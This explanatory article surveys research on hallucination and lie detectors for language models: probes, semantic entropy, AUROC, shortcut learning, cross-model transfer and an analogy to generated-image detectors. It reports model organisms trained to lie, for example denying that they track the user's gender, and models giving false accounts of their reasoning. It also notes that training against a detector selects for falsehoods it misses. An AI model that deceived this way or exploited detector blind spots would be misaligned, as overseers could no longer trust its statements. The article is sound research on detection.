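# Do falsehood detectors trained on one model's fabrications catch other models' errors?

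## What a falsehood detector reads and what it means for one to transfer

A falsehood detector is a program that scores a language model's statements for error or dishonesty. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Detectors built to catch mistakes are usually called hallucination detectors, and those built to catch deliberate falsehoods are usually called lie detectors. Companies want them to check answers before users see them, and safety researchers want them to audit models that might be concealing something.

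To build most of these detectors, researchers collect true and false statements from one or a few models, often by telling the model to write the false ones, and train a classifier to separate the two. The detector then has to work on later models and on mistakes that models make without being told to. One view is that it can, because false statements have something in common whichever model wrote them. The other is that detectors mostly learn the marks of the source of their examples, as many detectors of generated images and text have done.

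### False, represented as false, and machine-written

A falsehood detector might respond to whether a statement is false, whether the model that wrote it represents it as false, or whether a machine wrote it at all. In a carelessly built training set, these three properties occur together, so the data can't show which one the detector has learned.

A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model produces without being told to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. There is little reason to think that the model represented these answers as false, because it had no stored date for them to contradict and was guessing.

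A lie is a false statement that the model making it represents as false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to treat its user as a woman and to deny doing so. When the user asked it to translate into French a sentence that had to mark the user's gender, the model used feminine forms. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender, although its written reasoning just before had stated that it did. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model like this, which they train to show a bad behaviour so that they can test detection on it.

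Llama 2 Chat, a model from Meta, gave an ordinary true answer to a trivia question when it stated that fado is the national music of Portugal. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this as an example of an answer that stays the same however often the question is asked. The answer shares only one of the three properties, machine authorship, with the invented birthday and the denial about gender.

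*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie only if the model also intends the receiver to believe it, while Cooney and colleagues leave intent out. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes to be false. Such a statement can be objectively true, because a model with a mistaken belief may assert the opposite. The paper also describes two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same words are a lie from one model and honest from the other, and a detector that reads only the denial cannot tell the two apart.

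Natural errors, the mistakes that turn up in ordinary use, are also of several kinds. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term semantic illusion for a wrong answer to a question that the same model can answer correctly when the question is rephrased, or even when it is asked again in the same words. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception, by contrast, repeats the error every time and presumably represents it as true. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such misconceptions from confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, like the three birthdays.

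### Four kinds of detector

Some detectors read only text, such as classifiers trained on labelled passages and language models acting as judges. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used two styles of judging. In one, the model reads a transcript and scores from 1 to 100 how likely it is that the assistant was lying. In the other, the model answers the question "Did you lie?" about its own conversation. Text is always available, even when a company keeps its model's internals secret, and a judge can also read the model's written reasoning if the company releases it. However, the wording may not reveal a falsehood. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, point out that a text classifier can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source document never stated.

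Other detectors go inside the writing model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on them. The usual form is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w holds one learned weight per number, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, attach such a probe about 95% of the way through the model's layers and obtain a score for each token as the model writes it. The extra cost is negligible, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. They may also carry information that never reaches the page, for instance whether the model had a fact available or was guessing.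 The price is that the user needs access to the model's internals, and that weights fitted to one model's activations do not fit another's.

A probe can instead work on the activations of a different model as that model reads the finished text. Rathmayr and colleagues give a second model the source passages, the question and the answer, without having it generate anything, and train a probe on its middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, likewise use a small model that runs on the user's own machine, and compute eighteen features from its internals. The reading model is the model through which the detector processes the text; for a probe on the writer's own activations, it is also the writing model. A detector with a separate reading model can be applied to any writer,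 including one behind a closed service, but its verdicts may not hold up there because its weights were learned from particular writers' text. It also has no access to what the writing model represented while writing, except where that affected the words. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a survey of hallucination detection, treat using a separate reading model as a change in the signal itself, which researchers should report and not equate with direct access.

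The remaining kind computes an uncertainty score. The cheap versions use the probabilities that the writing model assigned to its own tokens: a low probability for the chosen token, or a spread over many plausible continuations, counts as a warning. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, uses repeated samples. The writing model answers the same question several times (ten in most of their experiments), a program groups the answers that entail one another, and the score is

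H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Three birthdays on three attempts make three groups of one third each, and H = log 3, or about 1.10. If every answer about fado names Portugal there is one group and H = 0. A score of this sort needs no labelled falsehoods, so it has no training examples whose peculiarities it could learn. But it measures consistency, and Farquhar and colleagues state plainly that it does not help with errors a model makes systematically. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) traces such confident errors to falsehoods in the text on which the model trained. A lie that a model repeats without variation would also score near zero.

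### Where the examples and their labels come from

The most realistic training examples are natural errors that somebody labels afterwards. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted their probes to 15,090 responses from a benchmark in which human annotators had marked every passage that the source documents did not support. They labeled a response hallucinated if it contained any marked passage. This label records whether the documents support the response, and Belikova and Rykov observe that a sentence can be true and still lack such support.

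Because human labelling is slow, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each name, date and citation on the web and label it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two as hallucinated. A human annotator who checked 50 items agreed with 84% of the labels. A detector trained on these labels is therefore trained on a fair number of wrong ones, and a true but obscure claim may count as an error.

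Prompted fabrications take much less work to collect. They are false texts that a model writes on instruction, usually to serve as training data. Cooney and colleagues ran each trivia question twice, once with standing instructions that encourage honesty and once with instructions that induce a lie. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under neutral instructions, which they took as evidence that it held the right answer. Each response could then be labeled by its instruction, with little extra work.

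The label "lie" is less secure than it looks because it depends on what the model represents as true, which researchers have to infer from its other answers. Ren and colleagues ask the same question three times without pressure, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, object that a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it is willing to state, so two contradictory answers may both be honest. They consider role-play ambiguous for a similar reason. Labelling is also difficult in practice. Hopkins and colleagues first looked for contradictions between neutral and pressured answers, then had another model review the candidates with full information, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

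Researchers can also create errors by altering a date or name in a correct passage and recording the change. The labels are then as reliable as the editor. Obeso and colleagues built a set like this to audit their automatic labeller, which found 729 of 904 inserted errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered details as errors. Belikova and Rykov warn that errors in edited or deliberately generated data may have features that come from the procedure that made them. They describe an intermediate method, in which researchers withhold a document the model needs and collect the real mistakes it then makes.

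### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives nine statements the following invented scores, and its user flags everything above 0.5.

| Score | The statement is | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | false | yes |
| 0.80 | false | yes |
| 0.70 | true | yes |
| 0.60 | false | yes |
| 0.40 | true | no |
| 0.30 | false | no |
| 0.20 | true | no |
| 0.15 | true | no |
| 0.10 | true | no |

Recall is the share of falsehoods that the detector flags, here three of four, or 0.75. The false positive rate is the share of true or honest statements that it flags, here one of five, or 0.20. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of true or honest statements that the detector doesn't flag, here (0.75 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.775. A detector that flags everything, or nothing, has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

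AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no threshold. According to Google's developer documentation, it is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. For a falsehood detector, the positives are the falsehoods. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a false and a true statement. The false one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

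The difference matters when a detector moves to a new model. If every statement from the new model scored half as high as in the table, the ranking would be unchanged and the AUROC would still be 0.85. But no statement would reach the 0.5 threshold, so recall would be zero and balanced accuracy would fall to 0.5. A good AUROC on a new model means that some threshold would work reasonably well, but the user can't determine that threshold from the AUROC.

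False alarms are also a bigger problem than the table suggests, because falsehoods are often rare. If one statement in a hundred is false, the detector in the table would catch seven or eight of the ten falsehoods in 1,000 statements, but it would also flag 198 true statements. Some researchers therefore report recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which here would mean about ten false alarms.

### Shortcuts

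A detector can score very well on all these figures without having learned anything about truth, if it relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in the training data but has no reliable link to the property of interest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance accuracy when the shapes were moved.

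A falsehood data set could have the same flaw. Suppose volunteers look up the answers to 500 questions and write them out correctly, and a single language model is told to answer the same questions incorrectly. The volunteers write in fragments and make typing errors, while the model restates each question in a tidy sentence. A classifier that flags tidy sentences would score an AUROC of 1.0. It would score 1.0 again on held-out questions, because their answers come from the same two sources.

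On other material, the classifier flags the model's true answers and misses the volunteers' mistakes. If a second model writes tersely, the classifier misses its falsehoods too. If the second model is also tidy, the classifier flags everything it writes, true or false. A researcher who tested only on that model's falsehoods would record a recall of 100% and wrongly conclude that the detector had transferred perfectly.

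Having one model write both the true and the false answers removes this shortcut but can leave another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that several earlier lie-detection probes were trained on data in which the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the conversation) was enough to predict the label. A probe trained on such data could be responding to the instruction to deceive.

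A detector can also score above chance by recognising the source of an answer when source only partly predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal marker on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Error rates also differ between the models that write the answers. In the benchmark that Rathmayr and colleagues used, GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3% of its responses and weaker models did so in more than half of theirs. If two models each give 100 answers, 10 of them false for one and 50 for the other, a detector that only recognises the second model reaches an AUROC of about 0.74 on the pooled answers, but exactly 0.5 on either model alone.

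### Four changes between training and use

A detector transfers if it still works on material that differs from its training data. The simplest case is cross-model transfer, which is the detector's performance on material written by a model that was absent from that data. Cross-model transfer fails if the detector has learned one author's habits, as in the invented example.

The type of error can change even when the model stays the same. A detector trained on prompted fabrications may later be used on natural errors. A model told to lie about a capital city typically has the right answer available and writes something else, whereas DeepSeek-V3 didn't have the correct birthday available and guessed. If the detector learned to recognize a conflict between the available answer and the written one, it may miss guesses.

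Lies also vary in kind. Hopkins and colleagues collected cases in which models contradicted facts they could state correctly, denied abilities they had, agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, and gave false accounts of how they had reached an answer. A detector may have learned from only one of these kinds.

Finally, a company might discard every answer that its detector flags, or train its model against the detector. Either practice selects for falsehoods that the detector misses. In the table of scores, for example, discarding the four statements above 0.5 leaves five, and the detector's recall on those is zero because the only falsehood among them is the one it scored at 0.30. Cooney and colleagues did not test this kind of selection, and they named training model organisms directly against detectors as an important next step.

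## The case that false statements share features whichever model wrote them

Suppose a model writes that the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1957. The correct year, 1954, appears so often in training text that most language models have it stored. When another model reads the sentence, its activations may reflect the mismatch between the written year and the stored one, and a probe on those activations could flag the error. The mismatch is the same whether the sentence came from a student, an old model or a future one.

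That is the best reason to expect cross-model transfer, and a version of it applies even to details the reading model has no information about. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier research that found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it has stored information about a given entity, such as a person. If a reading model has nothing stored about a cited article, a probe can treat the citation as risky, since models invent many citations. This signal is weaker than a mismatch because the reading model may also have nothing stored about a real but obscure article. But it still depends on the reading model's stored information, not on patterns particular to the model that wrote the citation.

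If this account is right, a detector should lose little accuracy when a different model writes the statements, and it should improve as the model reading them encodes more facts. It should also have trouble with statements from models that encode more facts than the reading model does, because it will mistake obscure true statements for fabrications.

### A test on five models

Obeso and colleagues published the most direct test in September 2025. They used five open models: two Llama models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (a model's learned numbers), and one each from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model answered thousands of questions on subjects such as medicine, famous people and court cases, and was told to give as many names, dates and other specifics as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then checked these details on the web and labeled them, and each token received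 the label of the detail it belonged to.

Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following penalty small, where pᵢ is the score of token i:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in s)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as a score moves away from its label y, which is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported. The first sum runs over all tokens. Most tokens lie outside any labelled detail, so the weight wᵢ is 10 for those inside one and 1 for the rest. The second sum runs over whole details, s, and uses only the highest-scoring token in each, because a labelled detail is often longer than the mistake in it. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong, and a probe should not have to flag "born". During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts by learning from every token and ends by concentrating on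 the highest-scoring token in each detail. At test time, a detail's score is also the highest score of any token in it.

For the cross-model test, the researchers also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the reading model's layers. On the larger Llama model's answers, the adapters raised the detector's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.90. Semantic entropy scored 0.71 on the same answers.

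The researchers trained each of the five detectors on its own model's answers and then used it to score the other four models' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model score. To check an answer by Qwen with the Gemma detector, they passed the finished text through Gemma and read Gemma's activations. This requires an extra pass through a model, but it varies which model wrote the answer while keeping the reading model fixed, which is the comparison needed to test the argument from knowledge.

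In a second experiment, the researchers trained a detector on Mistral's activations twice, once with Mistral's own answers and once with answers from the smaller Llama model. The AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. A company building a detector for a new model could therefore reuse labelled answers from an old one, which matters because web-checked labels are expensive.

The other two expectations also held. Detectors built on larger models did better on text by every model, although larger models also had more adapter weights, which may explain part of their lead. Every detector did worse on text by larger models than by smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state correct facts that a smaller reading model cannot verify. This fits the theory well, but it also means that an existing detector may do worse on the next, more capable model.

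Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found much the same with short answers to trivia questions. They trained detectors on three Qwen models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and on one Gemma model. The detector trained on the largest model was typically the best, whichever model had written the answer, and those trained on smaller models generally transferred worse to stronger models' answers. However, each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. Knowledge alone would not produce this pattern, so the detectors had probably also learned something particular to the model they were trained on.

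### New authors and new data sets

These experiments changed which model wrote the answers but kept the kind of question. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) changed each in turn. Its main data set was RAGTruth, the benchmark of answers by six models that Rathmayr and colleagues also used. A detector tested on RAGTruth can compare each answer with the supplied documents, so it needs little knowledge of its own. Itkin's detector computes 33 features for each word, including whether the word occurs in the source, whether a separate model classifies the sentence as contradicting the source, and how improbable the word is according to a small language model. A recurrent network, which takes neighbouring words into account, turns these features into scores.

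The detector reached an AUROC of 0.840 when trained and tested on all six models. When Itkin trained it on five models and tested it on the sixth, the mean AUROC was 0.808, and scores ranged from 0.781 on GPT-4 to 0.829 on Llama 2 70B.

Even this small drop may overstate how much a detector loses on a model it wasn't trained on. The 0.840 comes from pooling all six models' answers, and pooling raises a detector's score when some models err far more often than others. The best probe that Rathmayr and colleagues trained scored 0.894 on the pooled answers but averaged only 0.857 within each model, even though they had withheld no model from training. They also tested withholding a model, comparing scores on its answers with and without its text in the training data. The average change was close to zero, including when no test prompt appeared in training with any model's answer (−0.003). They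 put the possible loss from an unseen model at about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, though, so these results are weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a 2026 model.

Some of Itkin's features varied with which model wrote the answer. He compared hallucinated and correct answers to the same query. The small language model's uncertainty was 0.295 higher for the hallucinated answer when different models had written the two, but only 0.090 higher when one model had written both. Much of the apparent signal of error was therefore a difference in style between the models.

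Changing the data set lowered the score more. Itkin trained the detector on PsiloQA, a collection of question-and-answer examples from eleven models, and tested it on RAGTruth, where it scored 0.744. That is 0.096 below the 0.840 from training on RAGTruth and testing on the same material. But the drop reflects several changes at once. PsiloQA has different tasks, answers written by a different set of models, a third as many training examples and a far higher share of hallucinated words (53% against 5.6%). In the opposite direction, from RAGTruth to PsiloQA, the score was 0.634. Itkin reports no detector trained and tested on PsiloQA, so it is unclear how much of that low score comes from transfer and how much from PsiloQA being hard.

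The choice of baseline matters even more for the detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The detector is a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters that learned to score each token from GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems, in which four other models had marked the faulty passages. The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, on a scale of 0 to 100. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong.

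The detector still performed well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen 2.5 7B, but its F1 score was only 41.4 on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, against 64.6 on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to the same mathematics problems. Min and colleagues then retrained it on a mixture that added Gemini's mathematics and code by both models. Its score on GPT-4o-mini's code, a subject new to the original detector, rose from 49.4 to 73.6, but its score on Gemini's mathematics rose only to 42.5. Gemini's mathematical errors were therefore hard to find whether or not the detector had trained on Gemini's work. They may be subtler, or each solution may contain fewer wrong tokens, which also lowers F1.

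| Detector | What was new at test time | Score | Score with matching training data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itkin | Author | 0.808 AUROC | 0.840 (pooled) | 0.032 |
| Itkin | Data set, tested on RAGTruth | 0.744 AUROC | 0.840 | 0.096 |
| Itkin | Data set, tested on PsiloQA | 0.634 AUROC | not reported | unknown |
| Min and colleagues | Author (Gemini's mathematics) | 41.4 F1 | 42.5 | 1.1 |
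| Min and colleagues | Subject (GPT-4o-mini's code) | 49.4 F1 | 73.6 | 24.2 |

The loss on code is probably a little inflated, because the retrained detector flags more programs overall, including more correct ones. Still, where a suitable baseline exists, the loss from switching to a new kind of material is several times the loss from switching to text by a different model.

Mrykhin and Malykh saw this even when a single Gemma model both wrote and read the statements. They trained a detector on two of three data sets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested it on the third. An ordinary linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. They don't give matching baselines for Gemma on all three sets, but similar probes on the two larger Qwen models scored between 0.70 and 0.78 when the training data matched the test data. If false statements share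 features, these probes did not learn them from two data sets in a way that carried over to the third.

An earlier claim of transfer between models comes from Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*. They told six models from the Claude 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families to write false replies in conversations, and took the true replies from existing collections. Their detectors averaged an F1 of 0.938 (on a scale of 0 to 1) on falsehoods by the model that had supplied the training data, 0.846 on those by other models, and 0.867 on other tasks. Training on several models' falsehoods raised the score on other models' falsehoods to 0.878.

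This result is now mainly of historical interest. The falsehoods were all fabrications that models had been prompted to write, and the true and false replies came from different sources, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising text written to order. To guard against this, Xie and colleagues instructed the models to imitate the style of the true replies. The F1 measure is also a problem because each data set held three false replies for every true one. If the test sets had the same proportions and F1 refers to the false class, a program that flagged every reply would score 0.857, slightly more than the detectors achieved on a new author.

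### Shared questions and shared labels

The five models in the study by Obeso and colleagues answered questions from a common pool, and all five received the same 2,000 long-form test prompts. The researchers kept those prompts out of training, but the five models' answers must still contain a similar mix of details. A detector could do fairly well by learning which kinds of detail models tend to get wrong. For example, it might learn that they get page numbers wrong more often than capital cities. What it learned would carry over to any model answering similar questions, and it wouldn't need to compare the text with stored knowledge.

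Some evidence suggests that the detectors learned more than this. On medical questions from a source absent from training, the detectors with adapters scored about 0.90, as high as on familiar material. On mathematics problems, which contain no names or dates to check, they scored about 0.88. However, both tests used a model's own answers. The mathematics test also rated each solution by its highest-scoring token, so long solutions had more chances to look suspicious, and hard problems tend to have long solutions.

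The labels are a greater worry because one annotator, Claude 4 Sonnet, produced them for both training and testing. It missed about a fifth of the errors inserted in the audit, and it had not picked out any of those as details to check. The long-form test scores only the details that Claude picked out, so it excludes errors of this sort.

Claude's false alarms as annotator affect the detectors' scores. Suppose a fifth of the details it checks are false, and it labels all of those hallucinated, along with 15.8% of the correct ones, as in the audit. Nearly four in ten of the details labelled hallucinated would then be correct. Even a detector that separated true from false perfectly would score only about 0.81 against such labels, because it could only guess which correct details were mislabelled. The real detectors scored around 0.90. Perhaps more than a fifth of the details were false, or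 Claude was more accurate on the models' answers than in the audit, although Obeso and colleagues expected the audit to be the easier task. Or perhaps the detectors partly learned to predict what Claude cannot confirm on the web. That skill, which is different from detecting falsehood, would transfer very well to text written by other models.

The detectors with adapters scored 0.97 and 0.98 on trivia questions, whose labels don't depend on a web search because the answers are known. This is reassuring, but the researchers kept only questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time in five attempts.

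A good AUROC is also not enough for practical use. At a false positive rate of 10%, the best detectors caught about 70% of the hallucinated details in long answers, so an answer with fifty correct details would raise five false alarms on average. Obeso and colleagues also let their detector stop a model in mid-answer and substitute "I don't know". To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, they had to lose about half of the correct answers, and they judged the method not yet reliable enough for deployment. These figures all come from tests on text the model itself had written. For text by other models, the study reports only AUROCs, which don't show whether a threshold chosen on one model's text would suit another's.

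### Mistakes that models share

If the reading model also has 1957 stored as the date of *Brown v. Board of Education*, it has no correct date to compare with the false one. How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that they often do.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to fifteen models. On questions that several models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all fifteen was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement between models that were both wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so better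 reading models may not solve the problem.

A multiple-choice test may exaggerate the overlap because it offers every model the same tempting wrong answer. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) avoids this by studying Rust code that models write freely. Of the hallucinated modules (names of code libraries and their parts), 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other kinds of hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026) measured overlap more loosely, by whether two models hallucinate on the same questions, even if their answers differ. This overlap was about 70% for two Qwen models and often below 35% for GPT-5 paired with other models. The low figure for GPT-5 need not conflict with the finding about accurate models, because a model that makes few errors has fewer chances to overlap with others but may still give the popular wrong answer when it errs.

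A probe can detect some errors that both models share. The same-model detectors of Obeso and colleagues reached about 0.90, even though a model reading its own answer shares all of its mistakes. This is possible because many hallucinations are guesses, and activations can carry signs of missing knowledge even when no correct fact is available for comparison. Errors that both models treat as fact are the hardest to detect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a few such cases among difficult science questions, where GPT-4.1 and Claude chose the same wrong option, both with high confidence. The sample had only 46 questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

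The best evidence on probes comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They gave fifteen open models from five families the same true and false claims, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

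FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The share of false claims that two models both accept is the overlap expected by chance plus the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8%. When one model is the writer and the other the reader, the reader misses 20% of false claims in general, but 8.8 out of 20, or 44%, of those the writer accepts. A detector can therefore score much better on arbitrary falsehoods than on false claims that another model accepts.

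The measured values were close to those in the example. With one common type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.1% of the false claims on average. The figure was 13.3% when Gorbett and colleagues instead used the models' own yes-or-no verdicts, adjusted to accept as many claims overall as the probes did. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the verdicts (0.28 against 0.25). A second probe was right about only some two-fifths of the claims that the better probe got wrong. The study used fixed claims, and the researchers note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

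Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a reading model from a different family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Across individual pairs of models, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring a reading model's accuracy and how often it repeats the writing model's mistakes is therefore a better way to choose one than relying on its coming from another company. Drawing on different families has limits in larger panels too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and together supplied only about as much information as two independent judges.

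## The case that detectors learn their training source: generated images and machine-written text

Before chatbots came into wide use, researchers were training classifiers to tell generated images from photographs and machine-written text from human writing. These detectors also scored almost perfectly in early tests, and some worked on generators absent from their training data. Many then failed on newer generators. Researchers who investigated the failures found that some detectors had relied on incidental differences, such as file format, between the generated and human-made examples in their training data.

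People who doubt that falsehood detectors will transfer can cite this record. Researchers usually build both kinds of detector the same way and test them on other examples from the datasets they were trained on.

### From one kind of image generator to another

Around 2020, the most realistic generated images came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN enlarges a small grid of numbers step by step into a full-sized image, and the enlargement leaves faint, regular patterns that a classifier can detect. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fake or JPEG?* that a standard image classifier trained on one GAN's output could also recognise the output of others, especially if researchers had randomly compressed the training images or added noise to them. Researchers came to call the best of these detectors universal.

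The universal detectors generalized only across GANs. They did badly on images from diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Diffusion models leave different traces from GANs, and those traces vary more from one model to the next. Detectors trained on one diffusion model often did badly on images from another. The universal detectors had learned something that transferred between GANs, but it was a by-product of how GANs are built.

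### How compression became a shortcut

GenImage, a data set from 2023, was meant to test how well detectors work on images from unfamiliar generators. It contains about 1.3 million photographs and a similar number of images from eight generators. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's images and test it on all eight. ResNet50, a standard classifier, was almost always right on images from the generator it was trained on but did poorly on many of the others. Grommelt and colleagues found part of the reason.

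The photographs were JPEG files, most with a quality setting of 96 out of 100. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves slight artefacts. The generated images were PNG files, which discard nothing, so in every portion of the data JPEG artefacts meant that an image was real. The images also differed in size. Each generator produced square images of one fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels a side, while the photographs varied and were mostly around 450 pixels. ResNet50 takes images of 224 pixels a side, so a program first resizes every image, which leaves traces that depend on the original size.

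To test whether the detectors relied on compression as a cue, Grommelt and colleagues compressed the test images. Even at a quality of 95, accuracy averaged 54% across all combinations of training and test generator, close to guessing. The detectors still recognised photographs but now classified most generated images as real. This result alone did not show that they relied on compression, because compressing the images might have destroyed the traces that generators leave.

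They therefore tested the detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney on portrait photographs that had never been JPEG-compressed. It correctly classified 80.5% of them as real. This rose to 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. Photographs have no traces of generation for compression to destroy, so the compression itself must have made the detector more likely to classify them as real.

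Image size had a similar effect. The detector trained on 128-pixel images from the GAN BigGAN classified most photographs correctly but did poorly on very small ones. The Midjourney detector, trained on 1,024-pixel images, did worse on large photographs.

The researchers then removed the differences and retrained the detectors, starting with compression. They used only photographs of quality 96 and compressed the generated images to match. The new detectors did much better on compressed test images (67% at quality 95, up from 54%), but their accuracy on unfamiliar generators rose only marginally. Even this small rise was surprising, because the format difference was present in every portion of GenImage and so should have helped the original detectors transfer. One possible explanation is that diffusion models trained on JPEG files reproduce something like JPEG artefacts. The original detectors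 may have learned to tell real artefacts from one model's version of them, which is less useful for detecting another model's images.

The large gain came when the researchers also matched image size, which they could do only for the three generators with 512-pixel images. Average accuracy across the benchmark rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a newer type of classifier, even though the new detectors trained on less than a quarter of the original images. The researchers also converted the PNG test images to JPEG for the new detectors, which makes the comparison slightly uneven but is unlikely to account for a gain of that size.

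Some scores fell when detectors could no longer rely on image size. Those trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on images from Wukong, which also produces 512-pixel images. Size had separated real from generated images in both generators' portions of the dataset, so it had inflated the earlier score. Relying on size had lowered scores on generators with other image sizes. A detector can therefore do well on a new source simply because the same shortcut works there. This is a concern for the cross-model tests by Obeso and colleagues, which used shared questions and a single annotator.

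### Shortcuts in newer image detectors

Image researchers now know about the compression problem, and some correct for it before testing, but others still miss it. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran several open detectors on 2,000 face images, half of them generated by a GAN, and the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.996. A reviewer then prompted them to check the files. In a sample of 250 images from each class, every photograph used one compression table and every generated face used another, so a program could have sorted them by compression table alone.

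On a second collection of 80 screenshots, the same detector scored 0.456 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.59), no better than guessing. The detector may have lost a compression cue it depended on, or it may have failed on unfamiliar material for some other reason. Singh and colleagues did not re-encode the faces to find out which.

A broader audit comes from Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*. They measure how much a detector's score changes when they process an image:

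Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

Here C(x) is the detector's score for image x, with 1 meaning generated, and T is a transformation such as compression. The measure is the absolute value of the sum of two averages: the average change in score when T is applied to real images, and the same average for generated images. If compression only destroys evidence, the scores of real images rise towards the middle and those of generated images fall towards it, so the two averages roughly cancel. If the detector treats compression as evidence of one class, both sets of scores shift in the same direction and the measure can approach its maximum of 2.

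To demonstrate the measure, Ricker and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier three times on 800 photographs and 800 generated images. When they compressed images of both classes at random, the measure was 0.05. When they compressed only the photographs it was 1.06, and when they compressed only the generated images it was 0.88. The classifier hardly used compression as a shortcut unless only one class was compressed. The usual robustness test, which compresses both classes equally, gave similar results for the two biased detectors, although one treated compression as evidence of a photograph and the other as evidence of a fake.

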